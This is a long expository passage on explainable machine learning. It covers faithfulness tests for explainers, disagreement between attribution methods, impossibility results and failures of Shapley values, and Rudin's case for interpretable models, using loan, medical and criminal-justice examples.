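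Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, heatmaps are usually compared by their similarity, and two maps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be, so an explainer can do well by being noisy, as plain gradients often are. Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after the scrambling. In networks with connections that bypass layers, scrambling one layer may hardly alter the output, so the explanation shouldn't change much either.

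When Binder and colleagues instead covered image regions in order of importance, the ranking changed. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. This test uses altered images and has the same weaknesses as deletion, so it doesn't prove that Guided Backprop is faithful. In the sanity checks, a heatmap that stays the same when the model's output has completely changed is still a bad sign, but the amount of change is no basis for ranking explainers.

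### Planting a known cause

Researchers can plant a known cause and check whether the explanation identifies it. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure from Bastings and colleagues that does this for text classifiers. Researchers add an artificial shortcut to the training data, such as a particular word that always goes with one label. They confirm that the trained model uses the shortcut, then check whether explainers rank that word among the most important. Hints serve a similar purpose in tests of language models' self-explanations, because researchers know from the changed answer that the hint had an effect.

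*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the planted cause. It trains image classifiers with an artificial shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%. As the rate rises, the classifier relies more on the shortcut and does worse without it, so an explainer should give less weight to the real contents of the picture. The attributions of the paper's own explainer followed this decline, with a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. These correlations compare averages over many images, so they show that the explainer detects a trend, but not how often it is right about a single picture.

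A planted cause can also make an explainer look better than it is. In a well-known case, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures that a network had to sort into horses and cars. The watermark occurred mainly with one class, and many people concluded that the method can reveal what a network has learned. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes this inference and argues that attributions depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is. If so, the method might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both classes. Planted-cause tests therefore need a control in which an equally conspicuous mark is useless to the model.

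A planted cause can show whether an explainer finds a feature that matters, but not how much credit the feature should get. Even though the loan formula is completely known, explainers divide the 30 points from debt and late payments in different ways.

### Explainers that disagree

People who use explainers at work usually have several explanations of the same prediction, but rarely a planted cause to check them against. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree.

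They cared little about the exact numbers, and 24 of the 25 thought attributions from different methods weren't comparable. Most looked at the top five to ten features. They saw a disagreement when two explanations listed different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

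Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare the order of user-selected features, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

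In the loan example, the Shapley values are −10 for income, −15 for debt and −15 for late payments, while layer-wise relevance propagation gave 30, −30 and −10. The top two features are debt and late payments for the Shapley values, and income and debt for layer-wise relevance propagation. Only debt is in both pairs, so the feature agreement is ½. The two methods also give income opposite signs. Both explanations are correct because they use different references. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show that an explainer is wrong.

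Practitioners rarely have a method for resolving such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite explainer, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more, but two explainers that agree can both be wrong about the model.

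### What a faithfulness test has to specify

Disagreement between explainers would matter less if the tests could settle it, but the tests disagree as well. Shanklin and colleagues explain why by breaking a test down into three choices. It needs a set of comparisons, meaning the changed inputs on which to run the model. It needs an assessment rule, which determines what response counts in the explanation's favour. And it needs a way to combine the assessments into one number:

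faithfulness = *A*[ ℓ(ω) ], with the comparisons ω drawn from ν

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ the assessment rule and *A* the method of combining. They rewrote eight existing tests in this form, including these:

| Test | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | The attribution predicts the change in output | Average |
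| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features reset | Sets with larger attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Chosen features removed | Support for the decision drops | Single comparison |
| Deletion curve | Top-ranked features removed step by step | Support drops early | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the chosen features kept | Support stays high | Single comparison |
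| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Low-ranked features disturbed | The output hardly moves in either direction | Average |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests measure different things, rather than the same thing with different amounts of error, because each test defines its own quantity exactly. The loan tables support this view, since every figure there is exact and the rankings still differ. Shanklin and colleagues take "faithful" to require only that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour, which leaves open what the explanation says about it. For example, "debt and late payments" can mean that the refusal depended on those two features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests.

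Shanklin and colleagues also doubt that researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness, because all eight tests judge explanations by the model's outputs. This is partly because of which tests they included. Their scheme doesn't cover tests that change the model, such as ROAR, and someone who wants an explanation to match the steps inside a network seems to have a different idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of chosen features, where it is convincing.

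If the definition of faithfulness doesn't determine which test to use, the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. To make that choice, Shanklin and colleagues consider the explanation's form, the rules it has to follow and its purpose.

### How one bank's procedure selects reasons

Their example is a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling applicants the principal reasons they were rejected, as US law requires. The bank later applied to patent it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then calculates Shapley values for the gap between the applicant's predicted risk of default and that of an approved reference applicant, and reports the factors with the largest values.

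This procedure contains a faithfulness test, though Nair and colleagues didn't present it as one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that it selects the same reasons as a version of faithfulness correlation. The test resets groups of factors to the reference applicant's values and weights the comparisons as KernelSHAP does. A list of reasons does well if predicted risk tends to fall further when more of its factors are reset. Shanklin and colleagues then examine two of the choices involved, the reference applicant and the treatment of combined effects.

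They find good reasons to use someone who only just qualified as the reference. The applicant wants to know what separated them from approval, and one method in the official guidance compares applicants with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a much stronger one, at the 75th percentile of every feature in the favourable direction.

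The explanation still depends on which borderline applicant is used as the reference. In the loan example, the declined applicant's only problem is income if the reference is a late payer who earns 40 and owes 20, but debt if the reference is a late payer who earns 30 and owes 15. Averaging over many borderline applicants, as the guidance does, makes the choice less arbitrary.

The reasons conflict when factors have a combined effect. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, which together raise the risk score by 4 points but have no effect separately. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points,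 more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the bank's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

Ranking factors by what each would change on its own would fix this case, but like occlusion it would miss both factors whenever either one alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, and they leave the procedure's assessment rule and its use of a correlation for later work. They do show that a bank that wanted to call its list faithful would have to explain why dividing up the score gap should decide which reasons an applicant sees, when part of the notice's purpose is to help people find errors and improve their applications.

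## What can a correctly computed explanation still fail to tell?

If the reference applicant also earns 30, the declined applicant's income correctly gets a Shapley value of 0, because the two incomes are the same. But earning 10 more would raise the declined applicant's score from 40 to 50 and get the loan approved, so the 0 doesn't mean that income is irrelevant to the decision.

The attribution describes the difference between two people, but the applicant wants to know what would happen if their own income changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many kinds of model, attributions are not guaranteed to help answer such questions.

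### One attribution, opposite behaviour

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it divides the entire difference between the model's outputs for the case and the reference among the features. A method is linear, in this sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

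A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, with straight lines between the incomes shown here:

| Income | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at bank A | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Score at bank B | 45 | 40 | 35 | 50 |

Suppose an applicant earns 30 and the reference income is 40. Both banks give the applicant a score of 40 and the reference income a score of 50, so completeness requires an attribution of 40 − 50 = −10 at both. Yet a small raise would increase the applicant's score at bank A and lower it at bank B. The attribution can also change when the scores near the applicant's income do not. If bank A lowered its score for an income of 40 from 50 to 40, the attribution would become 0, although its scores for incomes from 25 to 35 would stay the same.

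The general proof uses the same construction. One can choose any behaviour for the model near the explained case, then change its behaviour further away until the attribution reaches any chosen value. Linearity extends the proof to models with more features, because the constructed model can ignore the additional ones.

This only works if the class of possible models includes such bent functions. The class of linear models doesn't, but large enough neural networks with ReLU units can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. The proof also assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true.

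Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. The user wants to decide whether the model's output rises or falls with a feature, and may use any rule that turns an attribution into a verdict. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly accepts "rising", for whichever rising model it handles worst. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects "rising", for whichever falling model it handles worst. For every possible rule,

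specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat it. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from those values.

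For any differentiable model, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change. It can do this better than methods that compare the input with a distant reference, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves there.

### Trained networks and direct queries

Real networks might avoid the theorem's worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image collections. For each dataset they trained ten networks, picked 20 test cases, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They then checked whether they could tell from the attributions which way the output moved and whether it moved much.

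SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all of these tests. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data. All the methods were close to chance on images.

The test of direction is less convincing than the theorem. It took a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, but the sign of an attribution also depends on whether the case lies above or below the reference. In the original loan comparison, income gets −10 because the applicant earns less than the reference applicant, yet earning more would help. SHAP could therefore fail this test even on a formula that only adds up its features. Bilodeau and colleagues note that other researchers have used attributions in this way, so the result is a fair warning about practice, but someone who interprets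 attributions more carefully might do better. The test of whether the output moved much avoids this problem because it used only the size of the attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. The applicant's question about income takes one query, with income set to 40 and everything else unchanged. Checking a whole range of values takes more queries. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its inputs, and a user wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 when one feature varies by up to 0.05. The researchers' formula gives a random query a 40% chance of revealing such a change, so five queries find it with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

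The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For a watermark made of ten pixels, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Reaching a 90% chance overall takes roughly 20,000 queries, far more than a declined applicant could make.

### Does the explanation rule anything out?

The theorem about complete and linear methods doesn't cover anchors or counterfactuals. In a paper revised on 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation rules out any model behaviour that was still possible given the prediction alone.

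They start from a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. F_predict contains the models in this class that give the explained case the observed prediction. F_explain contains those that would also have the same explanation. Now draw a random sample *S* of other cases and list all combinations of outputs that each set of models allows on them. The explanation is informative if F_explain sometimes allows fewer combinations:

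P( F_explain on *S* ⊊ F_predict on *S* ) > 0

Suppose the user knows that a score is a linear function of income, that it is 40 at an income of 30, and that its gradient there is 1. The user can then use the gradient to calculate the score at any other income. But if the function may also contain tiny wiggles, the gradient at that point could come from a wiggle, so it no longer rules out anything about other applicants.

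Günther and colleagues proved similar results for four types of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope | Functions with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| SHAP, marginal version | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with a precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
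| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |

The SHAP result depends on how flexible a deep tree is. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the explained case. A deep tree can place a tiny region around each sampled case and give it any output without changing that average or those outputs. A shallow tree has few regions, and once the sample and the explained case occupy all of them, there are no other outputs left to adjust.

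An anchor with a precision of 100% is informative even for a deep tree, because everyone it covers gets the same decision. The rule for late payers with a debt of at least 20 and an income below 40 was such an anchor. With a precision of 95%, any particular applicant covered by the anchor could be an exception. Similarly, a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one shows that every closer case gets the original decision, but the usual heuristic searches don't guarantee finding the nearest one.

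A limit on the slope makes an ordinary counterfactual more useful if the explanation also reports the new score. Clearing the declined applicant's flag raises the score to 60. If the applicant also knows that a change of one thousand in income never changes the score by more than 2 points, they can work out that the score will stay at 50 or more as long as their income is at least 25 thousand. Without that limit, the counterfactual shows only that one particular combination of features gets approved.

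The negative results in the table hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). This is partly because an explanation counts as informative only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty. By the same standard, a thousand of the bank's past decisions would reveal nothing about the next applicant if the model could be any function. People normally reason from probabilities, which Günther and colleagues leave for future work. The standard is lenient in another way, because excluding a single possibility in a small region is enough. The results cover only tabular data.

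### Credit for features that change nothing

An attribution can also mislead about the case it explains. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reported that exact Shapley values can be zero for a logically relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

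Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a two-feature example that translates easily into loan scores:

| | Owns a home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 60 | 60 |
| No guarantor | 80 | 0 |

Take an applicant who has a guarantor and owns a home, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common in the background data. The guarantor alone guarantees a score of 60, so home ownership is irrelevant. The average score is 50. It rises to 60 if one knows only about the guarantor and to 70 if one knows only about the home. The Shapley values are therefore

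guarantor: ½ (60 − 50) + ½ (60 − 70) = 0

home: ½ (70 − 50) + ½ (60 − 60) = 10

The home gets all the credit, although selling it would leave the score at 60.

This doesn't violate Shapley's axioms. Under them, a feature that never contributes gets a value of zero, but a feature with a value of zero can still matter. Here, the guarantor's two contributions, +10 and −10, cancel. The home gets credit because the calculation includes applicants without a guarantor, for whom the home makes a large difference. The values are wrong only if they are read as showing which facts settled the applicant's score, but that is a natural way to read them.

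Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such cases exist for models with arbitrarily many yes-or-no features. In one example, the model outputs 1 only if the fourth feature and exactly two of the other three are on. When all four are on, the output is 0. Switching off any one of the first three changes it to 1, but switching off the fourth never does. Yet the fourth feature has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

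It is unclear how often this happens in practice. With five yes-or-no features, the proof guarantees that a relevant feature gets zero in at least 14 of the about 4.3 billion possible functions. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds "fairly loose", so the true number may be far higher, but the proof doesn't show that such functions are common among trained models.

The researchers later attributed the problem to SHAP's value function, which averages the model's output, rather than to Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a replacement, and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe ways to compute corrected scores. Both use whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. If a set counts as 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the guarantor gets 1 and the home gets 0. This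 fits the logical question better, but the score no longer shows how many points a feature adds. The guarantee also has to hold for every combination of features, including combinations that no real applicant has.

### Features that cancel noise

Even when an attribution correctly describes what the model does with a feature, people can misunderstand why the model uses it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) focuses on suppressor variables, which are not themselves linked to the outcome but help a model remove noise from another feature.

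Their medical example involves blood pressure and age. Suppose normal blood pressure is 95 plus half a person's age, and the risk of a disease depends only on how far someone's reading exceeds that. The disease is equally common at every age. A good model computes

risk score = blood pressure − 95 − age/2

A 60-year-old with a reading of 140 scores 15. If the baseline is a 40-year-old with a reading of 115, who scores 0, the attributions are +25 for blood pressure and −10 for age. Both are correct, because the model subtracts half the age. But a doctor could easily conclude from the −10 that older people are less likely to have the disease, which is false. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might instead reject a good model.

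Haufe and colleagues list gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP among the methods that give credit to suppressors. Counterfactuals can also recommend changing suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods also did poorly on artificial data where the features linked to the outcome were known. Tests that delete features don't expose the problem. Deleting the patient's age makes the model predict worse, so these tests count age as important.

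An auditor checking a hiring model for discrimination might find that it gives weight to sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance at work, or to remove the influence of sex from another feature. The auditor can't tell which from the attribution alone, and also needs to know how the features and the outcome are related in the data.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want explainers to take the data into account. One approach, called Pattern, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the blood pressure example, it assigns zero to age because the risk score doesn't vary with age across patients. That is right for someone looking for signs of the disease, but it would mislead a patient whose age was recorded incorrectly, because correcting the age would change the risk score. The two people need different explanations, and calling either one "the importance of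 age" hides the difference.

### How far the replies reach

The impossibility theorems concern worst cases, so they don't show that attributions are typically as bad as guesses. Few banks would want a model that lowers a score after a small raise, and nothing in the proofs suggests that training usually produces one. But Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random rather than chosen to make the curves difficult. With suitable reference data, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope more than a quarter of the time. Their experiments on trained networks also suggest that failures aren't limited to worst cases, despite the weakness in the test of direction. And knowing that the theorems concern worst cases doesn't help someone who needs to rely on one explanation and can't tell whether their model is typical.

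Extra facts about the model can solve part of this problem. In the example of the two banks, the score at bank B rises by 3 points per thousand between incomes of 35 and 40. If the applicant knows that the score never changes by more than 1 point per thousand, they can rule out bank B's model. The score must then rise steadily to gain 10 points between incomes of 30 and 40, so the applicant can work out the score at every income in between from the attribution of −10. A limit of 3 points per thousand would leave both models possible.

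Smoothness alone is therefore not enough. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem still holds when the model's slope is limited, and Létoffé and colleagues constructed smooth models in which the feature that determines the prediction gets a Shapley value of zero. The limit on the slope has to be tight enough for the question, and someone has to establish it and report it with the explanation. Developers of shallow trees can do this easily. For a large network, a limit that holds for all inputs may be too loose to help.

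Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest expecting less from explanations. An explanation summarises a complicated function, much as an average summarises a set of numbers, and an average can be correct without revealing the largest number. People also know which question an average answers, which is what they call having an interpretation. Even though p-values have an interpretation, researchers often mistake a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true, when it is the probability of data at least as extreme as theirs if the hypothesis is true.

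By this standard, counterfactuals and anchors have an interpretation, but feature attributions as a group don't. They are all meant to show which features are important, yet they give different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues accept deriving a measure from agreed requirements as a way to justify it, but the axioms behind Shapley values don't settle what the values measure, because they leave the value function and the reference open.

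They recommend that researchers state the question before designing an explainer. If a direct measure already answers the question, people should use that instead. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model treats two groups equally should compute a fairness measure rather than check whether the attribution to ethnicity is small. Tests on standard datasets can't replace this step, because the best explainer depends on the question, just as the choice between the mean and the median as a summary of incomes depends on what someone wants to know.

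This reply works well against the charge that attributions are simply wrong, but a clear interpretation doesn't add missing information. "Your income accounts for none of the gap between you and this other applicant" is true and precise, though it is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know whether earning more would get them the loan. Counterfactuals can have the same problem. Bordt and colleagues consider them easy to interpret, but Günther and colleagues, who include Bordt and von Luxburg, prove that an ordinary counterfactual for a complex model may reveal nothing beyond the one case it describes.

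## How do explainers differ from models that are interpretable by design?

An explainer leaves the model unchanged and produces a separate explanation, which may describe the model inaccurately. The working parts of a model that is interpretable by design are themselves the explanation. For example, a bank that uses the loan formula can send a declined applicant the formula and the calculation 50 + 30 − 20 − 20 = 40. The applicant can then work out how a raise or a smaller debt would change the result, which an attribution often doesn't show.

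Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Her argument holds for surrogates, which are mostly what she means by explanations, but not for everything an explainer returns. For example, "With a debt of 15, your score would be 50" is true of the loan formula, though it leaves out most of the formula.

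### What "interpretable" requires

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of "interpretability". A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The loan formula is both simulatable and decomposable. A linear formula with ten thousand named features is decomposable, but it is too long for anyone to work through. A short formula whose inputs are called "factor A" and "factor B" is simulatable but not decomposable, because the names don't explain what the inputs mean.

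Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rules or decision trees are inherently interpretable. A compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts models by Lipton's criteria, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

The size of the whole tree matters less for a single prediction. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no tests can have about a million endpoints, but each case passes through only 20 tests. An applicant could therefore follow their own path even if nobody could read the whole tree. But even a short path can mislead. In the earlier guarantor example, anyone with a guarantor scores 60, whether they own a home or rent. If a tree tests home ownership first, the path for a homeowner with a guarantor is "owns a home, has a guarantor, scores 60". Owning a home makes no difference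 to this applicant's score, but they couldn't tell that from the path alone.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a series of conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the case. The loan formula's decisions fit into three lines:

1. If the applicant has no late payments and an income at least equal to the debt, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the income is at least twice the debt, approve.
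3. Otherwise, decline.

The declined applicant reaches the third line because 30 is less than twice 20. The explanation includes the fact that the first two rules did not apply, so long lists quickly become hard to follow.

A learning algorithm can find such a list from data. CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

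With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to exclude most without testing them. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

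Scoring systems add up points instead. One that Rudin describes estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Four items, such as being 18 to 24 at release, add a point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The published risks match the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1 − points))

so they run from 11.9% at −1 point to 95.3% at 4 points. People have written such systems by hand since at least 1928, and doctors use hundreds of them. The RiskSLIM algorithm learned this one by choosing a whole number between −10 and 10 for every feature, with a penalty for each number other than zero. Ten features already allow 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 17 trillion. Fitting an ordinary model and rounding its coefficients would be easier, but Rudin reports that this tends to give inaccurate scores.

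### Additive models and the asthma case

An additive model replaces the points with curves:

score = β + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *f*ᵢ depends on a single feature, so a reader can view it as a graph. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) counts the version without the second sum as mostly decomposable, because no feature's effect depends on another feature. In 2013 Lou, Caruana and colleagues added the pairwise terms *f*ᵢⱼ, which a reader can view as a grid of values. Explainable boosting machines, a widely used type of this model, build the curves and grids out of many small decision trees, each using only one feature or one pair.

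The loan formula is an additive model with one pairwise term, flag × debt. But the same formula can be written in more than one way:

50 + income − debt − (flag × debt) = 50 + income − 1.5 × debt − (flag − 0.5) × debt

Both versions give everyone the same score. For the declined applicant, the first has a debt term of −20 and a pairwise term of −20, while the second has −30 and −10. The graphs of a pairwise model therefore have no fixed meaning until its developer adopts a convention for what belongs in each term. If the applicant wants one number per feature, someone still has to divide the shared 10 points between debt and late payments, so even a readable model may need an explainer. Shapley values, for example, split the points equally.

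The standard example of why readable models are useful is a pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted patients' risk of dying and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Lipton explains that patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients could not have exposed this problem, because its predictions for them were correct.

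In an additive model, asthma appears as a separate term that lowers the risk, and a doctor can spot it before the hospital uses the model on anyone. An explainer could also reveal it, but only if someone used it on a prediction for a patient with asthma and paid attention to that feature. Rudin acknowledges that explainers can catch such faults. She discusses a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, and thinks either an interpretable model or an explained one would have exposed this.

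Finding the asthma term still took medical knowledge. The term is a negative number, and the model contains no information about why asthma patients survived. Readable weights can change sign when the developer adds other features. In Lipton's example, vaccination might be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor could still have misread the blood pressure model in the previous section, which subtracted half the patient's age, even though it was simple enough to work out by hand.

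### Prototypes and concepts

Pixels have no individual meaning, so a short formula over pixels would explain little. Prototype networks instead compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. During training, the network selects typical parts as prototypes for each class, such as the head or the feathers of a blue jay. For a new picture, it measures how closely each part resembles these prototypes and scores each class with a weighted sum of the similarities. In one of Rudin's examples, a network recognises a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, throat, feathers and belly to prototypes.

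The model calculates its prediction from the similarities, so they show accurately which matches counted. But an ordinary neural network computes them, so a reader can see that two heads match without learning whether the network responded to their shape, their colour or the background. Rudin criticises heatmaps for showing which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them, and a milder version of this criticism applies to prototypes. She reports that the prototype networks so far are about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from, but harder to train.

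Concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020, insert a layer of named concepts between the input and the prediction. Suppose the bank receives applications as handwritten letters. A neural network reads each letter and fills in three numbers for income, debt and late payments, and the loan formula turns them into a score. Training needs the correct values for both the concepts and the final answers, and it penalises errors in either. If the network misreads a letter and sets the late-payment flag to 1, a loan officer can change it to 0 and recalculate the score.

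The weak point is concept leakage, where a concept's value contains information that its name doesn't describe. For example, if people from one postcode default more often, the network might output their late-payment flag as 1.1 instead of 1. With a debt of 20, the deduction is then 22 instead of 20, and the score falls from 40 to 38. The formula is still readable and the sum still correct, but two of the points deducted for "late payment" are due to the postcode. Training can produce this distortion because it improves the predictions. Rounding the flag to 0 or 1 would prevent it there, but the network could still distort the income figure. One remedy is to train the two parts separately and give the second part only the correct concept values, so that training never pushes the first part toward such distortions.

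### Rudin's case and the replies

Rudin limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. In that case, a surrogate can predict the scores well from race without describing how COMPAS produces them. She prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

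She also argues that black boxes fit poorly into a court's work. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider this themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know that. With a published formula, they could see what was missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Such an error harms the prisoner far more than the company that sells the tool.

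The problem in this example is partly secrecy rather than complexity, and publishing COMPAS would solve much of it. Rudin notes that people designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would be interpretable if the company published it. In the first section's terms, it is a closed box but probably not an opaque one.

Lipton's earlier paper already contained some of the best replies to Rudin. He warns that choosing transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term aim of better health care. If a less readable model saved more patients, the hospital would need a good reason to reject it. He also points out that linear models often match neural networks only after developers have replaced the raw data with heavily processed features, which make the linear model harder to understand. In a study of hospital records over time, Lipton and colleagues found that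 linear models could approach a recurrent network's accuracy only with such features.

A practical reply is that people who need an explanation, such as a declined applicant or an outside auditor, often can't choose the model the bank uses. Rudin's argument is aimed at the bank and its regulators. She suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs as well, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The second proposal seems easier to defend, because it would produce evidence about each use without assuming the result.

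She admits that interpretable models take more work. Developers need specialist knowledge and algorithms for hard optimisation problems, and many organisations have no one with the training. But she argues that in high-stakes decisions the extra work costs less than a flawed model.

### Many equally accurate models

Why should an accurate model that people can read exist at all? Rudin's answer starts from the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one:

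*R*(ε) = { *f* : error(*f*) ≤ error(best) + ε }

A limited amount of data can't single out one model, so the set of models that fit the data well may be large, and its members may make different predictions. A large and varied set probably includes functions that a simpler function can approximate well, in which case it likely includes the simpler function too. Rudin's evidence that these sets are large is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

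This gives a reason to look for a readable model but doesn't guarantee finding one, because a set can contain millions of complicated models and no simple one. The argument is strongest when the outcome is hard to predict from the available data, as with future arrests and loan defaults, because many models then perform almost as well as the best one. It is weaker for tasks such as writing text, where a good model has to capture a huge number of regularities.

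Having many equally good models also causes a problem, because they can give different reasons for the same decision. In the reminder-letter example, one readable formula bases the refusal on the letter and another bases it on the late-payment flag. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem as an argument against post hoc explainers, and cites work showing that models with nearly the same accuracy can have attributions with opposite signs. Interpretable models have the same problem, but they let the bank see both formulas and use the one it is prepared to defend.

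### How much accuracy does it cost?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim concerns performance in practice, where extra flexibility may only fit noise, and she limits it mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records. On the training data, restricting a model to an interpretable form can never improve the best possible fit, and the λ in her formula sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

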